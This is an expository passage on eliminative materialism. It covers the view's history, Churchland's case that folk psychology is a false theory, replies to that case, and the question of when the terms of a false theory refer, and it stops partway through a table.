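# Eliminative materialism: whether beliefs, concepts and mental representations exist

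## What it means to deny that beliefs and representations exist

Eliminative materialism is the view that common sense is badly mistaken about how minds work, and that at least some of the mental states it recognizes do not exist. The best-known example is belief. On this view, nobody has ever believed anything, in roughly the way that nobody has ever been possessed by a demon. People's brains cause their actions, but nothing that happens in those brains is a belief. Eliminative materialists agree with dualists that beliefs are not brain states, but they also think there is nothing more to the mind than what happens in the brain, so they conclude that beliefs do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, an entry by the philosopher William Ramsey, credits the view with prompting much of the later work on how a physical state could be about anything, although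 early critics thought they could dismiss it in a paragraph.

### The everyday account and its terms

A woman looks out of the window, sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella. Almost anyone would say she took it because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Folk psychology is philosophers' name for this everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and for the assumptions behind it. A typical assumption, slightly shortened from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone who desires X and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y will, barring certain conditions, tend to do Y. If X is staying dry and Y is taking an umbrella, this assumption explains why the woman took the umbrella.

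Her belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition, in this case that it will rain. She could also fear or hope that it will rain, which would be different attitudes to the same proposition. People ordinarily assume that such states have causes and effects. The clouds cause her to believe that it will rain, and this belief, together with her desire to stay dry, causes her to fetch an umbrella. People also assume that these states have content, which is what a state or sentence represents or is about, and which makes it true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Her belief is about the weather, and it is false if the sky clears and no rain falls.

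Concepts are the components of such thoughts. The concept RAIN (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) is part of both her belief that it will rain and her belief that rain ruined last year's picnic. Psychologists often use the word "concept" differently, to mean the body of knowledge a person uses to sort and reason about things. In that sense, her concept of rain would include what she knows about clouds and puddles.

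A representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides a system by standing for it. If common sense is right, her belief is a representation. But suppose a vision scientist explains how her hand finds the umbrella by positing a state of her visual system that stands for the distance to the handle. That state guides her arm, and if it is wrong, she misses the handle. She need not have any opinion about the distance. The state is therefore a representation without being a belief, and a good deal depends on whether such states are possible.

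### Three targets of the denial

Eliminativism about a supposed kind of thing is the view that nothing of that kind exists, so a eliminativist position is clear only once the kind is specified. The three kinds at issue in this debate are beliefs, concepts and mental representations, and people who deny that one exists often defend another.

The classic target is belief as common sense conceives it. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland attacked it on the ground that folk psychology is a false theory. His argument also applies to desires, hopes and the other propositional attitudes, but not to the state that guides the woman's hand. He and Patricia Churchland accept that brains represent the world but deny that they do so by means of anything like beliefs. A network could, for example, store everything the woman has learned about weather across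 the same connections, with no part reserved for any one fact. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that if human memory works like certain networks of this sort, no separable structure in it stands for one particular proposition. The network would still process information about clouds and lead her to take an umbrella, but nothing in it would correspond to the phrase "her belief that it will rain". So one can deny beliefs and keep the inner representations of cognitive science, which is a natural position for anyone who thinks neuroscience will replace folk psychology with something better.

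Other philosophers, including Alexander Rosenberg and, in a more limited way, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, have argued that no naturalistic account of content will work and that inner states, or at least most of those that scientists treat as representations, have no content. A state without content cannot be wrong about anything, so it is neither a representation nor a belief in the ordinary sense. Someone who denied content of every kind would also have to deny that spoken and written sentences have it, including the sentence that stated the denial.

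The last target of eliminativism is the inner representations posited by cognitive science. Anthony Chemero, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as explicit eliminativism, treats an agent and its surroundings as one coupled system. He explains behavior by the mathematics of how that system changes over time, without positing anything inside the agent that represents things outside it. Someone who denies inner representations can still accept that public language has content. Whether they must also deny beliefs depends on what beliefs are. If beliefs are inner representations, they don't exist either. But if having a belief is being disposed to act and talk in a certain pattern, a person may have many beliefs and no inner representations.

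### What to make of "she believes it will rain"

The positions on belief come apart most clearly over a single sentence.

- A realist about beliefs holds that "she believes it will rain" is often literally true, because people do have such states.
- A reductionist is a realist who adds what the state is: some condition of her brain, perhaps described in computational terms.
- An eliminativist about beliefs counts the sentence as false, of her and of everyone else, however useful it may have been.
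- An interpretivist counts it as true if an interpreter who ascribes the belief to her can explain and predict her well by doing so, whatever her brain turns out to contain.
- A mental fictionalist does not take it literally, and hears it much as we hear that someone has a broken heart.

The eliminativist and the fictionalist agree that nothing in the woman makes the sentence literally true. But the eliminativist thinks people who say such things are making a mistake, while the fictionalist thinks they are engaged in a useful pretense and that no discovery about the brain could prove them wrong.

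### Light and demons

Eliminativists and reductionists can agree on every fact about the brain and expect the same science to replace the everyday account. They disagree about what the replacement would show. The philosopher Steven Savitt named the two possibilities in the 1970s.

In an ontologically conservative change, people replace a theory but still accept that the things it described exist. Physicists overturned many old ideas about light, but they identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation. In an ontologically radical change, people conclude that the things the old theory described never existed. Doctors once explained certain kinds of bizarre behavior by demons. They now explain it by schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome and other disorders, and nothing in the new explanations resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to be identified with a demon. Eliminativists about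 beliefs expect people to conclude that beliefs never existed, whereas reductionists expect beliefs to be identified with something in a new theory, as light was.

Dropping a word is not the same as dropping a thing. Doctors no longer speak of consumption, but the patients who had it really had a disease, the one we call tuberculosis. Nor does a category's uselessness to science show that it is empty. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, and gardens are full of them. (Ramsey's name for giving up a category in this way, while granting that its members exist, is kind dissolution.)

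To conclude that beliefs do not exist, an eliminativist must show both that our concept of belief sets some requirements a state must meet to be a belief, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. The first premise is fairly safe. The argument depends nearly entirely on the second, and therefore on how close a match is required, since light exists even though it did not match the old conception of light.

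### How the view took shape, 1925 to 1972

An early version of the idea appears in C. D. Broad's *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), which lists seventeen possible theories of how mind and matter are related. On one of them, which Broad named Pure Materialism, mentality is a "delusive characteristic", one that seems to belong to certain things but in fact belongs to nothing. Broad rejected this theory in a few lines, arguing that if mentality only seems to belong to things, then somebody misperceives or misjudges. A misjudgment is a judgment, and a judgment is a mental event, so mentality belongs to something after all. This argument eliminated four of the seventeen theories, and later charges that eliminativism refutes itself descend from it. It works best against the denial of everything mental, which is what Broad had in view. Someone who rejects beliefs but keeps other inner states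 that can also be mistaken has more room to reply.

The view still lacked a reason to think that common sense could be wrong about the mind. Wilfrid Sellars supplied one in 1956, in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". He proposed that our conception of the mental may come from a theoretical framework inherited from our culture rather than from direct observation of our inner workings. Sellars thought the framework was correct, but if our understanding of our own minds is a theory, it could be false.

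W. V. O. Quine came closer to drawing the conclusion in *Word and Object* (1960), where he wrote of mental states, "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" He then asked whether a physicalist who says this is repudiating pain and anger or offering a theory of them, and answered that there is no real difference. Paul Feyerabend, by contrast, argued in 1963 that our common-sense notions of the mental are notions of something non-physical, so if any form of physicalism is true, nothing corresponds to them.

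Richard Rorty developed these suggestions into a detailed position in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (Rorty 1965), but only about sensations. He set thoughts aside in a footnote, saying that talk of meaning and aboutness raises many separate problems. He was responding to a standard objection to the identity theory, which holds that sensations are brain processes. The objection is that identical things share all their properties, but a brain process cannot be nagging, as a pain can, and an after-image cannot be swift, as a brain process can. Some identity theorists answered by translating talk of sensations into neutral terms that leave open what sensations are. Rorty preferred what he called the disappearance form of the theory. It says only that what people now *call* "sensations" are certain brain processes, just as what people used to call a quantity of caloric fluid is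 the motion of molecules. Since there was no caloric fluid, we do not expect molecules to have all the properties it was supposed to have.

Rorty imagines a tribe whose witch-doctors eat sacred mushrooms and then see a demon beside each patient, with a different kind of demon for each disease. Visitors tell them that germs cause disease and mushrooms cause hallucinations. A witch-doctor can accept this and still believe in demons by saying that it takes both a germ and a demon to make someone ill. No failed prediction refutes him. The visitors can only reply that the explanation is simpler without demons, and Rorty thinks that is reason enough to say there are none. Future science might likewise make it simpler for people to report that their "G-fibers are firing" than that they are in pain. Rorty grants that no single thing can replace demons, since hallucinations account for the sightings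 and germs for the illnesses, whereas brain processes could replace sensations in both our reports and our explanations. That is why we say "there are no demons" but "sensations are nothing but brain processes". For Rorty, both statements mean that we could stop using the word to refer and still describe and predict as well as before.

James Cornman, a critic, named the view "eliminative materialism" in 1968. He objected that we experience sensations directly, so they are not posits like demons. He also read Rorty as holding that the word "sensation" denotes brain processes, not sensations.

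Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, asked whether there is any such position. They set Rorty's view between two others. Reductive materialists say that sensations exist and are brain processes. Strong eliminative materialists say that there are no sensations and that "sensation", like "unicorn", denotes nothing. Rorty wanted a position between these, and Lycan and Pappas argued against him with a dilemma. If being a sensation rules out being a brain process, then, given materialism, there are no sensations, and Rorty's view is strong eliminative materialism. If it does not, and "sensation" denotes brain processes, as on Cornman's reading, then Rorty's view is reductive materialism, because brain processes exist and "There are Xs" is true if the things that "X" denotes exist, so there are sensations.

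Lycan and Pappas made the same point using false beliefs. Rorty did not want to say that everyone who has ever reported a pain made an empirical error. But if the scientists of the year 3000 deny that there are sensations, and are right, then people in the 1970s who believed they had sensations were wrong. Lycan and Pappas considered a reply on Rorty's behalf, that "I am in pain" may commit the speaker only to something's hurting, whatever its nature. In that case Rorty denies only that there are irreducibly mental objects, and any identity theorist would agree.

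The dilemma is hard to escape, and it applies equally to belief and sensation. Either the word "belief" refers to some state of the woman with the umbrella, in which case she has beliefs, however badly we understand them, or it refers to nothing. The next generation inherited the question in this form. Lycan later described how the focus moved in the 1980s from sensations to the propositional attitudes, and added that no one accepts outright the claim that no creature has ever had a belief.

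### Who counts as an eliminativist

Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, defines eliminativism narrowly. Edouard Machery on concepts, Paul Griffiths on emotions and Valerie Hardcastle on pain have all recommended that scientists break up a familiar category, and other writers often describe their proposals as eliminativist. Ramsey thinks this is a mistake, because breaking up a category does not amount to denying that the things in it exist.

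Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, replies that this standard would exclude the founders of eliminative materialism. On his reading, Quine, Feyerabend, Rorty and Stich were proposing a method for deciding when to revise, replace or retire a psychological category under pressure from science. "There are no such things" is one possible conclusion of the method, reached late and conditionally. Ramsey thinks Quine and Rorty confuse elimination with reduction, but Tümkaya reads them as aware of the distinction and arguing that it matters little.

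The early texts give him a good deal of support. Rorty says in his first footnote that the issue is whether the identity theorist's prediction makes sense, not whether it is true. Lycan and Pappas observed in 1972 that most materialists of an eliminative bent offered the strong thesis as likely rather than established. But in the same note they name Feyerabend and Quine as the main exceptions, and both are among Tümkaya's four founders. Quine is hard for either side to cite because readings of him conflict. Cornman attributed to him the milder view that he also found in Rorty, while *The mind-body problem and Quine's repudiation theory* (2001) credits him with rejecting mental entities altogether.

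Even if Tümkaya is right about the history, the choice that Lycan and Pappas posed remains. Psychologists could use a method for retiring categories to decide when to stop using the word "belief". The method would not settle whether they were then like the doctors who stopped believing in demons or like the doctors who stopped using the word "consumption". Only in the first case would it follow that the woman never believed it would rain.

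## Why folk psychology might be a false theory

Beliefs could turn out not to exist, as demons did, only if the everyday account of the mind were badly wrong. Paul Churchland's 1981 paper is the best-known attempt to show that it probably is. His argument against the propositional attitudes has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and beliefs and desires are among the things it posits.
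2. Folk psychology is probably false, and so badly false that neuroscience will displace it rather than absorb it.
3. If a theory is false to this degree, the things it posits do not exist.
4. Therefore, beliefs and desires probably do not exist.

Churchland called folk psychology "a serious candidate for outright elimination" and said that the facts so far require only that we take the possibility seriously. Philosophers also dispute premise 3, since a theory can be false about things that exist, but this objection matters only if the first two premises hold.

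### Laws about beliefs

People are remarkably good at explaining and predicting what others do. Churchland thinks that explanations presuppose laws, at least rough ones, so people who explain each other's behavior must have a stock of such laws, even if they seldom state them. One of his examples is that anyone who fears that something is so wants it not to be so:

∀x ∀p [x fears that p → x desires that not-p]

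The symbols "∀x" mean "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". Another of his laws says that people tend to draw simple conclusions from what they believe:

∀x ∀p ∀q [(x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q) → (barring confusion, distraction, etc., x believes that q)]

If the woman at the window believes that the clouds are dark, and believes that if the clouds are dark it will rain, then she will believe that it will rain, unless something distracts her.

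Churchland puts these beside a law of physics:

∀x ∀f ∀m [(x has a mass of m, and x suffers a net force of f) → x accelerates at f/m]

The phrase "has a mass of *n* kilograms" describes something only when a number replaces *n*, just as "believes that *p*" describes someone only when a proposition replaces *p*. The law of physics relies on division, a relation between numbers, and the laws of folk psychology rely on relations between propositions, such as negation and entailment. Churchland concludes that the two theories have the same structure and differ only in the abstract objects they use. If he is right, the attitudes' relation to propositions is no stranger than a five-kilogram rock's relation to the number five, and it does not set minds apart from everything physical, contrary to what many philosophers had thought.

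The parallel holds for logical form, but it leaves out that a belief can be false. A rock's mass of five kilograms is not about the number five and cannot be false, so something about belief still needs explaining, even though both kinds of law quantify over abstract objects.

Treating folk psychology as a theory also lets Churchland answer the old question of how anyone can know that other people have minds. He thinks we accept that they do because this hypothesis explains what we observe better than its rivals, the same reason we accept any other explanatory hypothesis. A Martian with a very different psychology could reach the same conclusion about us.

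Still, hardly anyone who says "she believes it will rain" thinks they are applying a theory. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, trace the idea that they are to two sources. One is Wilfrid Sellars's story about imaginary ancestors whose language describes only public objects and behavior. A genius among them named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are not thinking out loud, and he explains this by positing inner episodes that resemble speech. He teaches the theory to his friends, who apply it to each other and eventually learn to report their own "thoughts" without first observing their own behavior. Sellars presented the story as fiction, but argued that if it were true, people would talk about their thoughts just as we do, and what they said would be both theoretical and fallible.

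The other source, cognitive science, suggests how people could use a theory of the mind that nobody taught them as children and that most adults could not state. In 1968 Jerry Fodor described a little man in the head who ties our shoes by looking up the instructions in a book. Cognitive scientists replace the little man with simpler and simpler mechanisms, but they keep the idea that a person can use information without being able to state it. English speakers who cannot state the rules of English grammar still use them, and they may use a theory of the mind in the same way.

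### What folk psychology leaves unexplained

Churchland has three complaints about this theory. To succeed, they must cast doubt on the claim that people really have the beliefs and desires we ascribe to them. Showing that some of the theory's general principles are rough or incomplete would not be enough. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, separate that claim from the general principles because a principle can be true even if the states it mentions don't exist. Churchland's law about fear, for example, has the form "for every x, if x fears that p …", so it would be true if nobody had ever feared anything.

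Churchland starts with what folk psychology fails to explain. It offers almost no account of sleep, in which people spend a third of their lives, of mental illness, or of why some people are more intelligent than others. It does not explain how people recall the relevant item from memory so quickly, or how a fielder catches a fly ball on the run. He emphasizes learning most. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and storing propositional attitudes, but infants and animals learn without language. He also says that the ability to form and store a rich set of beliefs is itself learned, so an account of learning that starts from beliefs can't explain how anyone comes to have them.

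Horgan and Woodward answer that a theory can be incomplete without being false. People use folk psychology mainly to explain ordinary actions, and no one ever had reason to expect it to explain sleep or muscular coordination. Scientists have often been wrong about what a theory ought to explain. Some eighteenth-century chemists explained the shininess of metals by the same factors that they thought made metals form compounds. Lavoisier's theory dealt only with the compounds, and critics considered this a fault, although he was right to leave shininess out. Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists do have detailed theories of vision, memory and learning, and that many of these use states recognizably like beliefs and judgments.

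This answers the objections about sleep and fly balls. Learning is harder to set aside, because folk psychology is itself about how people come to believe things. In a footnote, Churchland mentions a possible solution, Fodor's hypothesis that infants and animals think in an inborn, language-like medium and so never have to learn how to have beliefs. He rejects it, but defenders of folk psychology don't need it. An account of what people do with their beliefs could be correct without explaining how they learn to have them, just as a grammar of French can be correct without explaining how French babies learn to speak.

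### Twenty-five centuries without progress

Churchland also complains that folk psychology has not improved since the ancient Greeks. He says we explain human behavior hardly any better than Sophocles did. People also apply the theory to far fewer things than they once did. They used to explain the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, and they meant it literally. They have restricted such explanations to the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years. Churchland calls folk psychology a degenerating research program, a term he borrows from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

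Horgan and Woodward doubt that folk psychology has stagnated. They conjecture that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were more inclined to explain behavior by enduring character traits, while Europeans in the twentieth appealed more often to the situation. (They suggest comparing Jane Austen with the novelist John Barth.) People have also become more willing to explain actions by unconscious motives. And psychologists who posit belief-like states have made surprising predictions that experiments confirmed. Dismissing their work because folk psychology is old would be like rejecting every physical theory that mentions forces because the ordinary notions of pushing and pulling have not changed.

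Their best point is that progress is the wrong standard for judging folk psychology. Someone who explains why the woman took an umbrella is applying general knowledge to a particular case, as a detective or a historian does, rather than looking for new laws. Much of that knowledge is very old and true. A thousand years ago people judged that a rock had broken a pot, or that a camel had died for lack of water, and they were often right.

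These examples also weaken an induction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Churchland. It holds that folk physics, folk biology and folk epidemiology all proved radically mistaken, and that the mind is more complicated than anything they dealt with, so it would be astonishing if common sense had got the mind right. Churchland's own examples of mistakes include the beliefs that the heavens turn around us every day and that a moving object soon comes to rest if nothing pushes it. But common sense was right about the pot and the camel, and leaving such successes out of the count guarantees that folk theories will look unreliable.

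The defense has a gap. Physiologists can now explain why a camel dies without water by describing what water does in its body, but nobody can yet explain in the same way how a belief about rain moves an arm toward an umbrella. Churchland thinks this missing explanation counts most heavily against folk psychology.

### Isolation from neuroscience

Particle physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience form a single account of what human beings are made of and how they came to exist. That account already explains a good deal about perception and movement. Beliefs and desires have no place in it, and Churchland sees little prospect of reducing them to anything in it. He compares them to alchemy at the time chemistry was taking shape.

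Horgan and Woodward agree that a reduction is unlikely. An ideal one would match each term of folk psychology with a term of neuroscience so that the laws of folk psychology followed from those of neuroscience, and it would be strange if a theory so much older than neuroscience mapped onto it that neatly. But they deny that folk psychology must therefore be false. According to Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, each particular mental event is identical to a particular brain event, but no laws connect *kinds* of mental event with kinds of brain event. When the woman comes to believe that it will rain, her coming to believe it is an event in her brain. When her neighbor comes to believe the same thing, a different sort of event may happen in his brain. Both have the belief, and both beliefs can cause someone to fetch an umbrella, even if neuroscientists can find nothing interesting that the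 two events have in common. Horgan and Woodward find it odd that Churchland never mentions such an influential view.

Even if folk psychology is irreducible, it does not follow directly that it is false. But Davidson's view gives us little reason to think it is true. A defender of demons could say that each case of possession is identical to some event in the patient's brain, and that no laws connect possession in general with any kind of brain event. If this defense works equally well for demons, we need some other argument to show that we have better reason to accept beliefs than demons.

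### The alchemist's defense

Churchland makes a similar complaint about functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, not what it is made of. Mousetraps are a standard comparison. They can be wood or plastic, and they are mousetraps because of what they do. If beliefs are like this, creatures with very different brains could share them, and a theory of human neurons could not replace folk psychology, because it would miss what those creatures had in common.

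Churchland asks us to imagine an alchemist who defends his theory in the same way. In one version of alchemy, four spirits called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac enter base matter and give it its properties. Mercury, for example, makes metals shiny and easy to melt. Once chemists can do without spirits, the alchemist says that being "ensouled by mercury" was only ever a functional state, a disposition to reflect light, to liquefy when heated, and to unite with other matter in the same state. He adds that chemistry cannot replace alchemy, because alchemy describes an abstract level of organization that many kinds of matter can share. Churchland says that a defender of phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things, could make the same kind of argument.

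The story does show that a theory can be false even if it defines its states functionally. Such a theory still assumes that certain causes and effects go together, and they may not. The alchemist is wrong because his four syndromes don't match the real differences between substances, so knowing which spirits a thing "has" is a poor guide to what it will do next. Folk psychology likewise assumes that the states that make people say "it will rain" also tend to make them take umbrellas, cancel picnics and bring in the laundry. If they do, folk psychology describes a real pattern, and alchemy is a poor comparison. Churchland has not shown that they don't, so the analogy removes one defense of folk psychology without adding evidence against it.

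It also does not refute functionalism about the mind in general. Churchland says that the right theory of cognition may turn out to be functional, but he expects it to resemble folk psychology only about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy.

Churchland also answers philosophers who say that folk psychology describes how a rational person *ought* to think, and so cannot be refuted by how people actually think. He argues that the law that people draw simple conclusions from their beliefs doesn't set a standard merely because it involves logical relations. The gas laws involve arithmetical relations, and nobody thinks that gases ought to obey them. The law about drawing conclusions seems to set a standard only because we value the pattern it describes. Other laws of folk psychology describe patterns that nobody values, such as that a person who wants with all his heart for something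 to be true, and learns that it isn't, will usually be shattered.

### Predictive success

Churchland says that alchemists owed what control they had over matter more to skills they learned as apprentices than to their theory. Defenders of folk psychology think it has a much better record than alchemy. Almost everyone can predict that a driver approaching a red light will stop. When an umpire throws a star player out of a baseball game, the spectators look toward the hot-tempered manager, expecting him to come out, and he does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Patricia Kitcher are among those who argue that the best explanation of such successes is that folk psychology is roughly true and that beliefs exist.

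Churchland replies that people who hold a false theory often think it is successful. They overlook its failures and explain away anomalies, as defenders of phlogiston and vital spirits did. They may not notice how badly the theory is doing until they have another to compare it with. He suspects that folk psychology owes much of its success to "selective application and forced interpretation".

This argument is more convincing about explanations than about predictions. If we infer what someone wanted from what she did, and then explain what she did by what she wanted, the explanation can hardly fail. But if we predict that a driver will stop, an observer can see whether the driver stops without using any theory of the mind.

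Folk psychology may not deserve the credit for our successful predictions of what people will do. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Daniel Hutto's suggestion that many of these predictions don't depend on attributing beliefs to people. We could predict that a driver will stop at a red light by reasoning that she believes it is safest to stop and wants to be safe, but it is enough to know that most drivers stop at red lights. If most of our predictions work like this, we are rather like the alchemists, who got their results from practical know-how but credited a theory.

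Some successful predictions are harder to explain without beliefs. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner showed children a puppet named Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to the refrigerator. The children are then asked where Maxi will look for it when he returns. Children younger than about four typically say the refrigerator, while those older than five typically say the cupboard. The younger children's answer fits the rule that people look for things where they are, which usually works but fails here. Perhaps the older ones use the rule that people look for things where they left them, but that rule would fail if Maxi's mother had told him she moved the chocolate. One could keep adding rules, but it is much simpler to ask where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Cases like this are the strongest evidence that belief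 ascriptions track something real, though they don't show what it is.

### Whether folk psychology is a theory at all

The argument so far has granted Churchland's first premise. Some philosophers reject it because they think we predict what people will do without using any theory. On Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman's simulation theory, we use our own minds as a model of other people's. To predict what the woman at the window will do, I imagine seeing dark clouds and wanting to stay dry, and I let my own decision-making run on these pretend beliefs and desires. I decide to take an umbrella, but instead of fetching one, I predict that she will. If people predict each other this way, there seems to be no theory for neuroscience to refute. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols drew this conclusion in 1992, although they did not accept simulation theory.

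Two years later Stich had changed his mind. He and Ravenscroft pointed out that philosophers use "folk psychology" for two different things. One is a set of platitudes that nearly everyone accepts, or a theory that organizes them. For example, a person at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. The other is the mechanism in our heads, whatever it may be, that enables us to predict and explain what people do. Simulation theory is about the mechanism. If it is correct, the mechanism contains no theory of the mind, but people still accept the platitudes, which could still be false.

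So the eliminativist has to choose between two targets, and neither is ideal. The mechanism behind our everyday predictions may not be the sort of thing that can be false. It might contain only instructions, which can work badly but can't be untrue. Or it might be a neural network that stores information in a form that doesn't translate into any particular set of sentences. This possibility is awkward for Churchland, who thinks brains in general store knowledge in something like this way. If he is right, the mechanism may contain no theory for him to refute.

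The platitudes can certainly be false, but Stich and Ravenscroft see two drawbacks in attacking them. There may be several equally simple ways to organize the platitudes into a theory, and the resulting theories might posit different things. The platitudes may also play no part in how people make predictions. That would make them a less interesting target, but it would also help the eliminativist's case, because the success of our predictions would then be no evidence that the platitudes are true.

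There are other ways to deny that folk psychology is a theory. Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith have suggested that it is more like a scientific model, which people can use for prediction whether or not they think it describes what goes on inside anyone. *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat* (van der Burg and Eardley, 2000) compares it to a collection of technologies, which people may replace with better ones but do not refute.

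Ramsey, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks eliminativists can concede all of this. They need only a shared concept of belief that sets some requirements for what counts as a belief, and such a concept need not belong to a theory. Cherubs were presumably never part of anything like a scientific theory, but that is no reason to think they might exist. Even simulation theorists accept that we have mental concepts. Ramsey imagines that people might predict each other by simulation but mistake the states they feed into their decision-making for beliefs and desires.

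He is right that eliminativism can survive if there is no folk theory, but most of Churchland's evidence depends on there being one. Churchland objects that folk psychology cannot explain sleep and has not improved since Sophocles. Those are failings in a theory, but not in a concept, which isn't expected to explain things or make progress. Without a folk theory, the eliminativist would have to argue only from what the concept requires.

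### What would take the place of beliefs

Churchland ended his 1981 paper with three speculations about life after folk psychology. In one, neuroscientists describe the state of a brain as a set of "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions. Any sentence a person would confidently assert is a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, like a shadow on a wall. In another, people invent a new language that fits the workings of the brain much better than English does. Its strings of words are neither true nor false. Within two generations everyone uses it, and talk of beliefs disappears along with the old languages. In the third, implants connect people's brains directly, and the people connected might have no use for sentences. The two halves of a human brain already communicate through a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibers, which Churchland estimates can carry more than 200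 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English.

The shadow is the most useful of these images because it shows why he expects elimination rather than reduction. Solids of different shapes can cast the same shadow. In the same way, two people who both say "it will rain" might be in quite different states that lead them to act differently, and classifying them by their sentences would miss what governs their behavior.

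By 1989 Churchland had a more definite proposal, that understanding a thing or a situation consists in the brain activating a prototype, which is an activation vector for situations of that kind. On Churchland's account, whether the person can put this understanding into words is "an entirely secondary matter". An activation vector lists how active each neuron is at a given moment. For a brain with only three neurons, the list might be 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which also gives the position of a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. In a passage that van der Burg and Eardley quote, Churchland estimates that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons apart from the sensory ones, and that a typical specialized part of it has about a thousandth of these, so the space for that part has 10⁸ dimensions. If each neuron had only ten levels of activity, the part could be in 10^100,000,000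 different states, while the physical universe contains only about 10⁸⁷ elementary particles.

The numbers alone don't show that there are no beliefs. Suppose neuroscientists found that one region of this enormous space was active exactly when people were disposed to say that it would rain, take umbrellas and cancel picnics. They would have found the belief that it will rain, much as physicists found out what light is. Churchland needs the further claim that no pattern in the space matches our beliefs well enough.

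Churchland hopes that a better theory of the mind will lead to better social practice, but Van der Burg and Eardley see no guarantee that ordinary people could use such a complicated theory at home or at work. Everyday talk about motion did not change when Einstein's physics replaced Newton's. This is a good reason to doubt that people will stop talking about beliefs, but not a reason to think that beliefs exist. Churchland himself allowed in 1981 that neuroscientists might discard beliefs while everyone else carried on as before.

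Churchland would replace beliefs with activation vectors, which still represent the world. He calls them "stunningly complex and fine-grained representations", and the subtitle of *Activation vectors versus propositional attitudes* (Churchland, 1992) is "how the brain represents reality". If the woman's brain activates its prototype for an approaching storm when the dark shape outside is only smoke, it has misrepresented what is there, and she may take an umbrella she does not need. The vectors therefore have content, although they do not have the form of sentences. An argument that no physical state can be about anything would count against them as much as against beliefs.

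## When a false theory's terms refer to nothing

Eliminativists often leave unstated the third premise of their argument, that the things posited by a badly false theory do not exist. They usually have in mind a claim about reference, the relation between a word and what it picks out. "Sheep" refers to sheep, and "phlogiston" refers to nothing. They reason that if folk psychology is false enough, "belief" also refers to nothing. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Stich called this step a weak spot in the usual arguments for eliminativism. His own earlier arguments had relied on it.

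### Planets, phlogiston and caloric

Ptolemy was very wrong about what the planets are and how they move, but the planets he described do exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, think it would be a joke to say that Copernicus and Galileo discovered that Ptolemy's planets do not exist.

When Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen, chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist. They could have said instead that phlogiston was oxygen and that they had been wrong about its properties. Physicists likewise decided that there was no caloric, the "exquisitely elastic" fluid they had thought heat consisted of, although they identified temperature with the average kinetic energy of molecules.

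All of these theories were seriously false, so falsity alone cannot explain the difference. Ramsey and colleagues found no general account in the philosophy of science of when a theory change is ontologically radical. They recommend looking in the new theory for something we could identify with the old posit, and concluding that the posit does not exist if everything in the new theory seems "deeply and fundamentally different" from it. Since nobody has a measure of how deep a difference is, they admit that the conclusion is "bound to be a judgment call".

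### Lewis's definition of theoretical terms

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis argued that there is a general method for defining a new theory's terms using only words we already understood. Most philosophers of science thought this was usually impossible. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis applied the method to common-sense psychology, which he called "folk science rather than professional science, but a theory nonetheless".

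Here is how the method works for a toy theory with only three claims:

1. Seeing dark clouds usually causes the belief that it will rain.
2. The belief that it will rain, together with the desire to stay dry, usually causes people to take umbrellas.
3. A person can lose the belief that it will rain without losing anything else she has stored in memory.

We join the claims into one long sentence, replace "the belief that it will rain" with *x* and "the desire to stay dry" with *y*, and say that there are such things:

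∃x ∃y [(seeing dark clouds usually causes x) ∧ (x and y together usually cause people to take umbrellas) ∧ (a person can lose x without losing anything else she has stored in memory)]

The symbol "∃x" means "there is an x such that", and "∧" means "and". Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s. It contains none of the mental-state terms that the theory introduced, but it still describes the roles those states play. If exactly one pair of states makes the sentence true, then "the belief that it will rain" names the state in the *x* position and "the desire to stay dry" names the state in the *y* position. We can therefore define the two terms together without using either to explain the other. If neuroscientists found a brain state in the *x* position, it would follow from the definition that this state is the belief. They would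 not need the separate law that many philosophers had thought necessary to link the two.

If no pair of states makes the sentence true, the terms name nothing. But this standard is too strict, and Lewis relaxed it. Cohnitz (2007) explains in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* that Lewis allowed a theory's terms to refer if the theory is only a little wrong. The terms refer to nothing if the theory is so wrong that nothing comes close to filling the roles it describes.

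Whether beliefs exist can then depend on what we count as a close fit to the theory. Suppose scientists discover one of the following about the woman with the umbrella, and that nothing else in her fits the theory better.

| What they find | Does she have the belief if all three claims must hold? | Does she have it if two are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate stored state that clouds cause and that sends her for an umbrella | Yes | Yes |
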